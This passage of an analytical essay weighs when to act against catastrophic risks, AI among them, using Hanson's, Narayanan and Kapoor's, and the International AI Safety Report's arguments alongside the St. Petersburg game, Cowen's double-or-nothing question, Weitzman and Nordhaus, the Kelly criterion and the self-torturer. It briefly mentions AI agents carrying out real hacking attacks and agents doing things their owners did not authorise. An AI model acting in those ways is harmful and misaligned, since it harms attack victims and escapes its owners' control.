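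Events in 2026 partly support him. After the hacks by AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed, The Indian Express reports. But the evidence did change the public position of several companies building the technology. An ambiguous warning can persuade some of the people who matter, even if it never persuades everyone. People can also agree in advance on which sign will count as a warning.

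Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people have to act before they are certain, but the inequality $p > C/L$ never required certainty. It requires some estimate of the probability, and an unknown threshold doesn't provide one. The same reasoning would have applied to the AI systems of 2015, which turned out not to be close to any such threshold. Stopping AI development altogether would be very expensive, so the case for it depends on other arguments that the probability is high.

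Leicht therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a clear picture won't arrive in time. They disagree about which mistake people could recover from. Leicht worries about a law that locks in the wrong barriers and wastes political support, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a catastrophe that leaves nobody to correct anything. The second mistake is far worse if their estimate of the danger is even roughly right, but if it is much too high, most of the harm will come from bad laws.

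### Gradual progress as a reason to wait

The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to improve gradually, like earlier broad technologies such as energy and transport, and rejects the idea that it will change suddenly. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects many companies to sell systems of similar ability and people to deal with most problems as they appear. Competition would limit the harm any one system could do. If an AI stopped doing its job properly, its owner would replace it, and liability insurance would cover damage to others.

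Hanson accepts that a single discovery can cause a jump in a narrow field. He argues that such jumps average out across a category as broad as mental work, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead of all the others. He also argues for delaying work on how to control AI, because people have usually needed to know in detail how a system works before they could control it, and because money invested now will pay for more research later.

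The Epoch index supports Hanson's view that AI progress is smooth, apart from the break in 2024. But smooth progress can still be fast, and the lead-time rule calls for an early start even without a sudden jump. Hanson asks why early work on control would be especially valuable if AI progress isn't unusually uneven. One reason is the response lag.

Hanson's point about investment also depends on a long wait. At a return of 5 percent a year, money invested for 20 years will pay for about 2.7 times as much research, but money invested for two years will pay for only about 10 percent more. Researchers who start two years later may not be able to make up the time. Some of the detail Hanson wanted to wait for has also arrived. Companies now use AI agents for research, and agents have carried out real attacks, so people studying how to control them can study existing systems instead of imagined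 ones.

His argument remains strong against work that tries to anticipate every feature of a distant technology, because most of that work will be wasted if the systems change completely before the danger arrives. It is weaker against work on problems that are likely to persist, such as detecting when an agent does something its owner didn't authorise.

### Slow adoption and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish new AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's use of those products. Methods can improve very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from use, which changes over decades.

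Their historical example is electricity. Factories did not see large productivity gains until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. AI has spread unevenly. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals, and failures like this make hospitals cautious.

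If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, whether AI changes too fast to regulate depends on how quickly the AI in use changes, rather than how quickly new systems are developed. A regulator concerned with AI in hospitals can study the systems hospitals use, which may change slowly enough for the findings to remain true.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do more than wait. Governments should make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, they argue, and rely on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the main protection against catastrophe. The Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reports that they see no sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, whereas insurers have data they can use to set prices. It lists protection for democratic institutions and measures that would help however AI develops among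 their forms of resilience. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

The drifting-quantity model shows why paying for better measurement is different from waiting. If the measurement error has variance $r$ instead of 1, the lowest variance that researchers can reach is

$$\frac{\sqrt{q^2+4qr}-q}{2}$$

With $q = 1$, halving the typical error reduces $r$ to 0.25 and the lowest variance from 0.62 to 0.21. Waiting longer with the old instruments would never achieve that. Better tests and access to unreleased models can therefore be worth paying for even if the technology never settles.

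The main weakness of the argument from slow adoption is that a catastrophe doesn't need many users. The average hospital or factory may take decades to adopt AI, but a single company can use it to develop more powerful AI almost at once. METR's study suggests that this is already happening at Anthropic, where AI appears to account for most of a near doubling in the rate of progress. A criminal group can also use an AI agent for hacking without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. So although slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, it is a much weaker reason to expect warning of a catastrophe.

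Declining to estimate a probability also doesn't remove the need for one. A government that spends money on resilience but refuses to restrict AI development is acting as if the chance of catastrophe is too low to justify the restriction. Resilience is useful over a wide range of probabilities, so the government doesn't need a precise estimate to invest in it. But resilience helps only with disasters that leave enough people and institutions to recover.

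### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, calls the choice facing governments an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make protection impossible.

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reply to this kind of reasoning in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. They agree that early rules may target the wrong danger. When steam trains were new, officials worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. They also agree that failing to act is a decision with consequences. But they reject the choice between bad rules and dangerous inaction because it assumes that governments have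 only one chance, when lawmakers can change a rule as they learn more.

Revising rules promptly is the best answer to the dilemma where the harm is limited. It also weakens the case for waiting for a lasting paradigm, because a rule with the wrong target is then only a temporary problem. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that lawmakers often don't revise rules promptly, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. The European Commission has announced that it will revise the AI Act, but commentators attributed the decision largely to pressure from the US government, so it is better evidence that a rule can change than that it will change for the right reasons.

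The answer works less well for a catastrophe, because governments may have many chances to correct a rule but only one to prevent an irreversible loss. That favours acting early with rules that are easy to change, if someone keeps measuring the technology. With fast drift, an estimate that is ten periods old has 17 times the variance of a current one, so a government that stops measuring will soon have little idea how to change its rules.

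## The St. Petersburg game and repeated double-or-nothing bets

Researchers can fail to measure a quantity accurately because it drifts while they measure it, but some averages never settle even when nothing changes. The standard example is the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2^n$ dollars if that takes $n$ tosses. Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version in a letter of 1713, and the game is named after the St. Petersburg journal in which his cousin Daniel analysed it in 1738.

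The player has a one in two chance of winning 2 dollars, a one in four chance of winning 4, a one in eight chance of winning 8, and so on. The expected prize is therefore

$$\frac12\cdot 2+\frac14\cdot 4+\frac18\cdot 8+\cdots = 1+1+1+\cdots = \infty$$

Someone who maximizes expected value should pay any finite price for a single play. Yet a play has a three in four chance of paying $4 or less, and only a one in 512 chance of paying more than $1,000. Every possible prize is finite, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, so the game's expected value is greater than any prize it can pay.

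Arguments about timing borrow several features of this game and its relatives, and some of the comparisons are much better than others.

### An average that never settles

A player who doesn't know the rules and decides to keep playing until the average prize is stable will never stop. The mathematician William Feller proved that the average over $n$ plays grows roughly as $\log_2 n$, the number of times you double 1 to reach $n$.

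Out of $n$ plays, about $n/2^k$ end at toss $k$ and pay $2^k$ dollars each. Each prize size therefore adds about $n$ dollars to the total, or 1 dollar to the average. Only the sizes up to about $k = \log_2 n$ are likely to turn up, so the average is about 10 dollars after a thousand plays, 20 after a million and 30 after a billion.

A player learns very little from a long calm stretch. A thousand plays typically bring in roughly 10,000 dollars. The next thousand then have an 11 percent chance of including a play that pays at least 16,384 dollars, more than the first thousand combined.

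If losses from some kind of disaster follow a pattern like that of the St. Petersburg game, a government that waits for a reliable average will never get one, and its estimate in the meantime will usually be too low. Whether real disasters follow this pattern depends on how quickly larger losses become rarer. Suppose the chance of a loss bigger than $x$ falls as $x^{-k}$. The average exists only if $k$ is above 1, and in the St. Petersburg game $k$ is 1. Halving the typical error in an average takes four times as much data for most everyday quantities, eight times as much if $k$ is 1.5, and about two thousand times as much if $k$ is 1.1. So even when the average exists, estimating it may take too long to help with a decision this century.

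Data can help even in the St. Petersburg game, so the comparison doesn't show that they never help. The share of plays that pay more than 4 dollars settles quickly, and after a thousand plays it is usually within a percentage point or two of a quarter. A stopping rule based on how often losses exceed some fixed size can work where a rule based on average damage can't. The player could also learn the odds of every prize from the rules, without playing. For a real danger, studying the mechanism may likewise reveal more than counting past disasters.

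### Doubling the world or losing it

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put a different gamble to Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. He agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce, and felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, 2022).

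Cowen then offered Bankman-Fried a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried added the condition that the two Earths must not interact. If they shared a universe, people from the first might eventually have colonised the second anyway, so the copy would add less. Cowen accepted this condition and asked whether repeated play wouldn't lead to nonexistence. "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence," Bankman-Fried answered. He admitted soon afterwards that this kind of arithmetic breaks down with infinite values and that nobody has a good account of them, but he thought the problem mattered.

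The table shows what the game does to a world worth 1 at the start.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Value if it is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

Bankman-Fried is right about the expected value. If a million separate worlds each played ten rounds, about 1,190 would survive, and together they would be worth 22 percent more than the original million. But a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, since another round always adds 2 percent to the expected value, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. No number of rounds is best, and the same problem arises when wealth grows under a constant hazard.

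Cowen's name for repeated double-or-nothing bets is a little loose, because a player in the St. Petersburg game keeps the prize when the run ends, whereas a lost double-or-nothing bet destroys it. Double-or-nothing bets match a catastrophic risk more closely because they repeatedly expose the same irreplaceable thing to destruction. Playing another round corresponds to continuing without an intervention.

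Its odds are extreme, though. A 3 percent gain with a 1 percent chance of ruin also gives expected growth of 2 percent a round, and the chance of surviving ten rounds is then 90 percent. Anyone who reports only the expected growth leaves out the chance of survival, which matters most to people because they have only one world.

### Infinite expected losses

Expected losses can be infinite as well. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derived a result of this kind that he called the dismal theorem. His model compares the present with a time about two centuries away. Let $y$ be the logarithm of future consumption as a multiple of today's, after climate damage. The value of an extra unit of consumption $c$ is $c^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is relative risk aversion, as in the model of prudence described earlier. What people should give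 up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future is then proportional to

$$\int e^{-\gamma y} f(y)\,dy$$

where $f(y)$ is the probability density of $y$.

If $y$ follows a bell curve and people know its spread, the integral is finite. If they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, they must allow for it being much larger than the data suggest. This replaces the bell curve with a Student's t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of $|y|$. In the bad tail, $e^{-\gamma y}$ grows exponentially, which outweighs the tail's decline. The integral is therefore infinite, and people should be willing to pay any amount for a little more safety. This holds for any $\gamma$ above zero and any finite amount of data.

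More data make the density fall faster, so the terms in the integral start growing again only at lower levels of consumption. If $\gamma$ is 2, this happens below 1 percent of today's consumption when the density falls as the tenth power of $|y|$, and below a billionth of a trillionth when it falls as the hundredth power. Nobody could survive at that second level, so the infinity there comes entirely from physically meaningless outcomes.

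Weitzman also tried to show that the bad tail is fat in practice. He averaged the upper estimates from 22 studies of how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles, then allowed for greenhouse gases released from thawing soils. Assuming only gradual remedies, he put the chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries at 5 percent, and of more than 20°C at 1 percent. He called these figures unbelievably crude, but argued that this is a poor reason to wait for better figures, because the vaguer the probabilities of extreme events are, the more weight those events should get.

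He capped the loss in his model rather than conclude that the world should spend everything it has on the climate. He based the cap on something like the value of a statistical life (the rate at which people trade money for a lower risk of death), but applied to civilisation. This makes the expected loss finite, but its size depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to set.

### Nordhaus's reply

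The economist William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters, but in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) he found that the theorem's conditions don't hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) goes through these conditions. One is that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even if it were one in 10 to the power of a million. No society behaves that way, and it is hard to see why one should.

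The tail also has to be fat enough for the level of risk aversion. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction $c$ of normal is $c^k$. The expected value of an extra unit is then

$$\int_0^1 k\,c^{\,k-1-\gamma}\,dc$$

which is finite only if $\gamma$ is smaller than $k$. Nordhaus estimated $k$ from two sets of past economic disasters, one of them covering 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and got values from about 2.3 to 4.5. He argues that with a $k$ of 3 the theorem would need a $\gamma$ of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

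That threshold looks one too high. It would be right if $k$ were the exponent of the probability density, but he estimates $k$ from the cumulative distribution, so the threshold should be $k$ itself. His lowest estimates of $k$ come from the largest disasters, and for those a $\gamma$ of 2.5 would be enough to reach the threshold. The evidence against a dangerously fat tail is therefore weaker than he suggests. National slumps are also a limited guide to a global collapse, because no other country would be left to trade or send aid.

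Nordhaus uses ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C, and a firm upper limit removes the infinity. Weitzman had already argued that even if physics caps the temperature, economists know so little about the damage at such temperatures that the loss is unbounded for practical purposes. His method for estimating probabilities is harder to defend, because averaging the worst-case figures of separate studies isn't the same as combining their evidence. Nordhaus gives an example in which averaging overstates the answer 18-fold.

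His most damaging objection for deciding when to act is that the theorem contains no policies. If the expected loss is infinite whether a government acts this year or next, comparing the expected losses doesn't show which year is better. And if no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice of policy.

The same difficulty arises in the St. Petersburg game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Colyvan's "Petrograd game", which always pays one unit more. It is obviously better, but both games have infinite expected value. Colyvan instead takes the difference between the two payoffs for each outcome and averages the differences, which gives exactly 1. A government could likewise ask how much harm an intervention avoids in each scenario, without first adding up the total loss. This method fails if the differences themselves have infinite expected value.

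Nordhaus also offers a practical test, using building codes for earthquakes. Planners first work out how far from a fault to allow building if they ignore anything rarer than a once-in-a-century earthquake. Then they include once-in-a-thousand-year earthquakes, then once-in-ten-thousand-year ones, and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, they can ignore the extreme tail. If it grows from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the tail determines the policy. A government could test the date of an intervention the same way, by adding rarer and worse scenarios and checking whether the best date keeps getting earlier. This seems more useful than arguing over whether the expected loss is infinite.

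Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case in which the answer never converges, though he thought the possibility deserved constant attention. Weitzman replied to Nordhaus's first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the "simple basic ideas" than to the particular form he had given them.

### Limits on resources and on value

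The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St. Petersburg game by saying that anyone who offers it is a liar, because no bank is indefinitely large. A limit on the bank makes the game's expected value finite. If the bank has about a million dollars and pays out everything when it owes more, one play is worth 21 dollars. With a billion dollars, it is worth 31. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek and Smithson reply that even a tiny chance that the bank will pay any prize in full makes the expected value infinite again.

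For catastrophes the limit is fairly natural, since people can't lose more than everything. The loss $L$ is then finite, and the inequality $p > C/L$ applies as before. But a limit on resources does little to protect Cowen's player. If the world can't become more than 1,024 times as valuable as it is now, a risk-neutral player stops after ten rounds, when the chance that anything is left is 0.12 percent.

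Another response is that extra wealth matters less the more one has. Gabriel Cramer wrote in 1728 that twenty million coins would please him no more than ten million, and Daniel Bernoulli proposed ten years later that the value of wealth grows as its logarithm. Either idea gives the original game a finite value. Menger showed in 1934 that Bernoulli's version isn't enough, because a game whose prizes grow fast enough still has infinite expected value. Ruling out every such game requires an upper bound on value.

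A bound does produce a stopping point for double or nothing. Suppose a world of size $x$ has value $x/(x+B)$, which can approach 1 but never reach it, so that $B$ is the size at which the world is half as good as it could possibly be. Another round is worthwhile only if

$$0.51\cdot\frac{2x}{2x+B} > \frac{x}{x+B}$$

which works out as $x < B/49$. People who think the world is already more than about 2 percent of the way to $B$ shouldn't play even once.

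Nobody knows $B$. A bound is plausible for one person's enjoyment of money, but much less so for the value of additional happy lives, because it is hard to see why the people on a second Earth would matter less just because the first one exists. Bankman-Fried was risk-neutral because he refused to accept that they would. Someone who shares that intuition and still wants to turn down the bet has to stop maximising expected value, and doing so creates its own problems.

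### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The naturalist Buffon argued in 1777 that sensible people disregard very small probabilities. A healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within a day, although mortality tables put the odds at about one in 10,000, so Buffon treated any chance smaller than that as negligible. If such chances are ignored, the St. Petersburg game is worth 13 dollars.

The advice Buffon's rule gives depends on how one divides up time. A catastrophe with a chance of one in 10,000 each month falls at Buffon's limit, and someone who ignores it every month ignores an 11 percent chance over a century. The rule also gives contradictory advice on double or nothing. Someone who plans the whole game in advance finds that the chance of surviving 14 rounds is below one in 10,000, and plans to stop after 13. But a player who has won 13 times faces another bet with a 51 percent chance of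 success, and the rule gives no reason to refuse it.

Nicholas Smith defends a modern version of the proposal to ignore small probabilities. His cut-off can differ from one decision to the next, which avoids the problem of ignoring half a million one-in-a-million events whose probabilities add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Smith shows only that people may ignore small probabilities, but solving the paradox requires showing that they must. Isaacs has shown that Smith's principles can also lead someone to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

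Lara Buchak suggests giving good outcomes less weight as they become less likely, for instance by squaring their probability. The 51 percent chance of a second Earth then counts as 26 percent, and the first round is worth only 0.52 Earths, less than the one the player already has, so the player never starts. The St. Petersburg paradox returns if the prizes grow faster, and to avoid it Buchak also has to ignore some probabilities altogether.

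A cut-off for ignoring small probabilities hardly matters for the risks people argue about most, because a 5 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe is far above any level that Buffon or Smith would neglect.

### Betting only part of what one has

Gamblers can avoid ruin by staking only part of their money. The Kelly criterion says to stake the share that maximises the average logarithm of wealth. With an even-money bet that wins with probability $p$, that means choosing the share $f$ that maximises

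$$p\ln(1+f)+(1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

and the answer is $f = 2p-1$. At odds of 51 to 49 the gambler should stake 2 percent. Wealth then typically grows by 0.02 percent a round and takes about 3,500 rounds to double.

The blogger Scott Alexander applies this reasoning to dangerous technology. In his example, a gambler who wins each double-or-nothing bet 75 percent of the time should stake half his money. Someone who stakes everything five times in a row ends up with 7.6 times the original sum on average, but has a 76 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that society can absorb the occasional loss, as it did with leaded petrol and thalidomide. But building a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything, however good the odds. If people try ten such technologies, each with an even chance of going well, they have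 one chance in 1,024 of surviving them all. He accepts that some risks of this kind are small enough to take, and that never building advanced AI would also be a sad outcome.

Critics object that the Kelly criterion presupposes logarithmic utility. Someone for whom twice as much is exactly twice as good should stake everything every time, so the criterion can't show that Bankman-Fried is wrong. It does have one attraction that doesn't depend on utility, which is that over a long series of bets a Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed share. But a risk-neutral player cares about the average over all outcomes, and staking everything gives a higher average.

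The Kelly criterion is also too cautious if applied strictly. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a Kelly gambler would refuse to stake everything even if the chance of losing were one in a billion. Nordhaus's asteroid example has the same absurdity. Alexander avoids it by allowing very small risks of ruin, but he then has to treat ruin as a finite loss to decide which risks are small enough. That brings back the original dispute over $p$ and $L$.

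Declining a bet is safe for a gambler, who keeps the stake, but a society that gives up a technology may face another catastrophe that the technology would have prevented.

Alexander's conclusion still seems right for most people, who care more about losing the only world than about doubling it. The criterion sets the size of the next step but doesn't give a date for stopping. Developers can continue with small experiments as long as the odds are good and any failure would be small. If a step can't be made small enough for its failure to be survivable, they shouldn't take it.

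### What the game leaves out

Cowen's player knows the odds and can learn nothing from waiting. If the chance of winning were instead either 61 or 41 percent, with equal probability, the average would still be 51 percent, and a player who had to decide at once would still have an expected value of 1.02 times the starting value. A player who could find out the chance first would bet only if it was 61 percent, which would raise the expected value to 1.11 times the starting value. The game's setup excludes this option value, so the game can't show whether research is worth waiting for.

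The odds in the game also stay the same in every round. A real hazard rate may rise as a pollutant accumulates, or fall as engineers find better safeguards. If a pause would cut the chance of ruin from 49 to 25 percent, the expected value of the next round would be 1.5 times the stake instead of 1.02, and even a risk-neutral player should pause as long as the delay reduced that value by less than about a third.

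Finally, the player can only bet everything or stop, while governments can take partial measures, such as restricting the most dangerous uses of a technology or preparing for the damage. A player who could keep a tenth of the world out of the bet would give up a tenth of the expected gain, or 0.2 percentage points in the first round, but could no longer lose everything.

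## Choices in which one more delay always looks better

Tyler Cowen's player loses everything by accepting one bet too many. Someone can also lose everything by waiting, if each delay brings a small gain but postponing forever brings nothing. A government is in this position if it puts off a costly intervention so that the economy can grow, and the catastrophe would destroy those gains too. Some of these problems have a best time to stop waiting, but in others a later time is always better.

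### Selling a company that may fail

Yuxi Liu's *An optimal stopping paradox* (2019) describes a company whose value grows by the same amount each year but which may shut down at any time. The owner gets the company's value by selling it, or nothing if it shuts down first. The company survives for $t$ years with probability $e^{-\alpha t}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant hazard rate, and is then worth $\beta t$. Liu argues that the owner faces the "exact same problem" at every moment, so an owner who decides to wait at the start will wait forever and receive nothing.

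But the problem changes, because the owner has more to lose as time passes. Waiting another year adds $\beta$ to the price and risks losing $\beta t$ with a probability of about $\alpha$. The gain is larger than the expected loss until $\alpha t = 1$, so the best date to sell is

$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

At a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, waiting stops being worthwhile in year 50. Another year's wait gains $\beta$ whenever it is taken, but the average loss grows from about $0.2\beta$ in year 10 to $1.2\beta$ in year 60.

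Liu considers fixing the date in advance, but wrongly thinks that an owner whose company had survived until then would be irrational to sell. The plan is time-consistent, meaning that the owner still has reason to carry it out when the date comes. An owner who repeats the calculation in year 30 still gets year 50. By year 50 the expected loss from waiting has caught up with the gain, so selling is the right choice.

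Discounting the future brings the best date to sell forward, because a discount rate works like an extra hazard. A rate of 3 percent moves the date from year 50 to year 20. Liu also claims that discounting doesn't help because waiting always adds something, but waiting also puts the existing value at risk. Starting with a more valuable company therefore brings the date forward as well. If the company starts out worth 20 years of growth, the best date is year 30.

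The general rule is to wait as long as the value's percentage growth rate exceeds the hazard rate. A value of $\beta t$ grows at a rate of $1/t$, which keeps falling. If the value rose as $t^3$, its growth rate would be $3/t$, and the best date at the same hazard rate would be year 150, when the company has only a 5 percent chance of still existing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives a similar rule for a firm whose research could cause a disaster that wipes out its industry. If its rival's technology stays fixed, the firm should stop when further research would raise profits at a lower percentage rate than the hazard rate.

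### Growth that outpaces the hazard

Suppose instead that the company's value grows at a constant percentage rate $g$. The expected price from selling in year $T$ is then $e^{(g-\alpha)T}$. If $g$ is larger than $\alpha$, the expected price rises without limit as the owner waits longer, while the chance of receiving anything falls towards zero.

The table compares the two kinds of growth at a hazard rate of 2 percent a year. One company gains 1 unit of value each year, and the other starts at 1 unit and grows by 5 percent a year.

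| Year of sale | Chance the company survives | Expected price, steady growth | Expected price, 5 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61% | 15.2 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 37% | 18.4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 14% | 13.5 | 20 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 3.7 | 403 |
| 500 | 0.005% | 0.02 | 3.3 million |

For the company that grows by 5 percent, Liu is right that the owner faces the same problem at every moment. The growth rate exceeds the hazard rate by as much in year 200 as in year 1, so the owner always has the same reason to wait. Selling later is always better than selling sooner, but never selling is worse than selling on any date.

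This requires growth to outpace the hazard forever. If the growth rate starts at 5 percent and falls by 0.05 percentage points a year, it drops to the hazard rate in year 60, which is the best time to sell. So an owner who expects growth to slow eventually has a hard but ordinary forecasting problem.

### The wine and the trust

The philosopher John Pollock described a similar puzzle without any risk. His example from 1983, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), is a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" that keeps improving forever. Whenever people drink it, they would have done better to wait another day, but if they always wait, they never drink it. The puzzle arises only if the drinker lives forever. Someone with a 2 percent chance of dying each year, whose wine improves by a constant amount, should drink it in year 50, like the owner of Liu's company.

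A trust can outlive its founder, which makes it a more realistic example. *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (Landesman, 1995) considers a trust whose money will go to fighting famine and poverty when it ends. The money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do, so ending the trust later always does more good. Trustees who insist on doing the most good will therefore never end it, and so will help nobody.

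Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) describes a foundation with $100 million and a disease that always costs $100 per patient per year to treat, adjusted for inflation. The foundation can pay for a million treatments now. If it invests the money and earns 3 percent a year after inflation, it can pay for 4.4 million in 50 years, or 19 million in a century. A donor who cares only about people who are alive can also keep delaying. The donor in *The Philanthropist's Paradox* wants to help the people alive at the time of each decision, and invests in 2017 to give in 2067. By then there are new people to help, so the same reasoning leads to another delay until 2117.

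The foundation could also spend its 3 percent return every year, which would pay for 30,000 treatments a year forever without reducing the original $100 million. This isn't the best plan either, because spending only half the return would pay for more treatments a year from about year 47 onwards. But both plans help people now, unlike saving forever, which never helps anyone.

Robin Hanson, quoted in *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, gives an extreme example of what patience could earn. He calculates that a 2 percent annual return would multiply an investment by a googol, a 1 followed by 100 zeros, over 12,000 years, even after allowing for only a one in a thousand chance that anyone exists to receive the money. That chance corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.06 percent a year. At a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, the expected return would be about a tenth of the original investment.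 Nobody can forecast the chance of war, theft or mismanagement accurately enough over 12,000 years to know which hazard rate is closer, so the case for waiting that long is very weak.

### The self-torturer

Slow harm can create a similar trap even when nothing grows forever and the outcome is certain. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man attached to a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Each week he may try all the settings, and must then either return to his current one or advance by one. He receives $10,000 for each advance and can never permanently go back. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million, but be in so much pain that he would gladly return all of it to switch the device off.

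Each week he seems to have a good reason to advance, since he gets more money and feels no worse. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Quinn compares him to people who eat or smoke too much, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013). An overeater enjoys one more bite and looks no fatter for it, but very many bites do make him look fatter.

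The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applies the puzzle to pollution in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005). A common explanation for environmental damage is that polluters get the benefits while other people suffer most of the harm. Andreou argues that a single person, or a group in perfect agreement, could also ruin their environment by accepting one negligible harm after another.

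The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) connects this with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of someone who drives a gas-guzzling car for fun and seems to do no meaningful harm. The reasons for choosing a particular climate target are often too vague to rule out a slightly higher one. According to Andreou's argument, even a world government could gradually raise its emissions limit until the limit no longer protected anyone.

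### Do the steps make no difference?

The argument for advancing to setting 1,000 assumes that every step is an improvement, that the man should judge each step separately, that he can't commit himself in advance, and that he must never settle for an option when he prefers another. Rejecting any of these assumptions might give him a way to stop.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, presents the case for denying that every step is an improvement. Suppose that $V(n)$ is the overall value of setting $n$ to the man, counting both money and pain. Then

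$$V(1000)-V(0)=\sum_{n=0}^{999}\bigl[V(n+1)-V(n)\bigr]$$

The left side is negative, because he prefers 0 to 1,000. At least one of the changes on the right must therefore be negative too, whether he can feel it or not.

Suppose each step adds one unit of pain, and $n$ payments are worth $20\sqrt n$ units because extra money matters less to him the more he has. His best setting is 100, which leaves him 100 units better off than at the start. At 400 he is no better off than at the start, and at 1,000 he is 368 units worse off. Any setting from 50 to 150 gives him at least 91 percent of the best result, so he doesn't need to stop at exactly the right step.

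An objection, which Budolfson also discusses, is that someone who starts at the best setting and gets a single offer to advance might reasonably take another $10,000 for an increase in pain he can't feel. In the numerical example, accepting would leave him only 0.0025 units worse off. So small a loss may explain why accepting looks reasonable, but it doesn't show that a thousand such steps would be harmless.

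Denying that the steps are harmless works best for pollution, because scientists can measure or estimate harms that nobody feels. Budolfson compares the self-torturer with the standard economic analysis of pollution, in which the best level is the one beyond which another unit does more harm than good. A tax can then charge people for each unit, so the drive in Sinnott-Armstrong's example would carry a small charge for a small harm. Governments have even less reason than drivers do to call their steps negligible, since delaying emission cuts by a year affects far more pollution than one drive.

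### Choosing a plan

Quinn's solution is to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't allow this, because when the man reaches his chosen setting, he would still prefer the next one and can have it. The philosopher Michael Bratman replies that the man should expect to regret abandoning his plan, because it is his best protection against sliding into terrible pain.

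White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this criticism applies only to people who made a plan. Suppose the man never makes one, trusts himself to stop before the pain gets too bad, and ends up at 1,000. He has clearly made a mistake, even though he hasn't broken any rule about keeping to plans.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the whole series of choices can be mistaken even if no single choice was irrational. A fairly painless life is a vague goal, like writing a good book. An author doesn't have to work on any particular day but will never finish without working on some days. White finds this incomplete and proposes that the man should judge his choices by the plans he could reasonably have made at the start, even if he made none. This standard is useful for governments because it means a legislature that has postponed a decision ten times can't excuse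 itself by saying it never set a deadline.

Planning helps less when growth outpaces the hazard forever. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes a plan that is rational to choose from one that is rational to carry out at every step. Selling in year 50 is both for Liu's company, but there is no best plan for the company that grows by 5 percent forever. Even after choosing a date, an owner who wants the highest expected price will have a reason to postpone the sale when that date arrives.

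### Binding oneself

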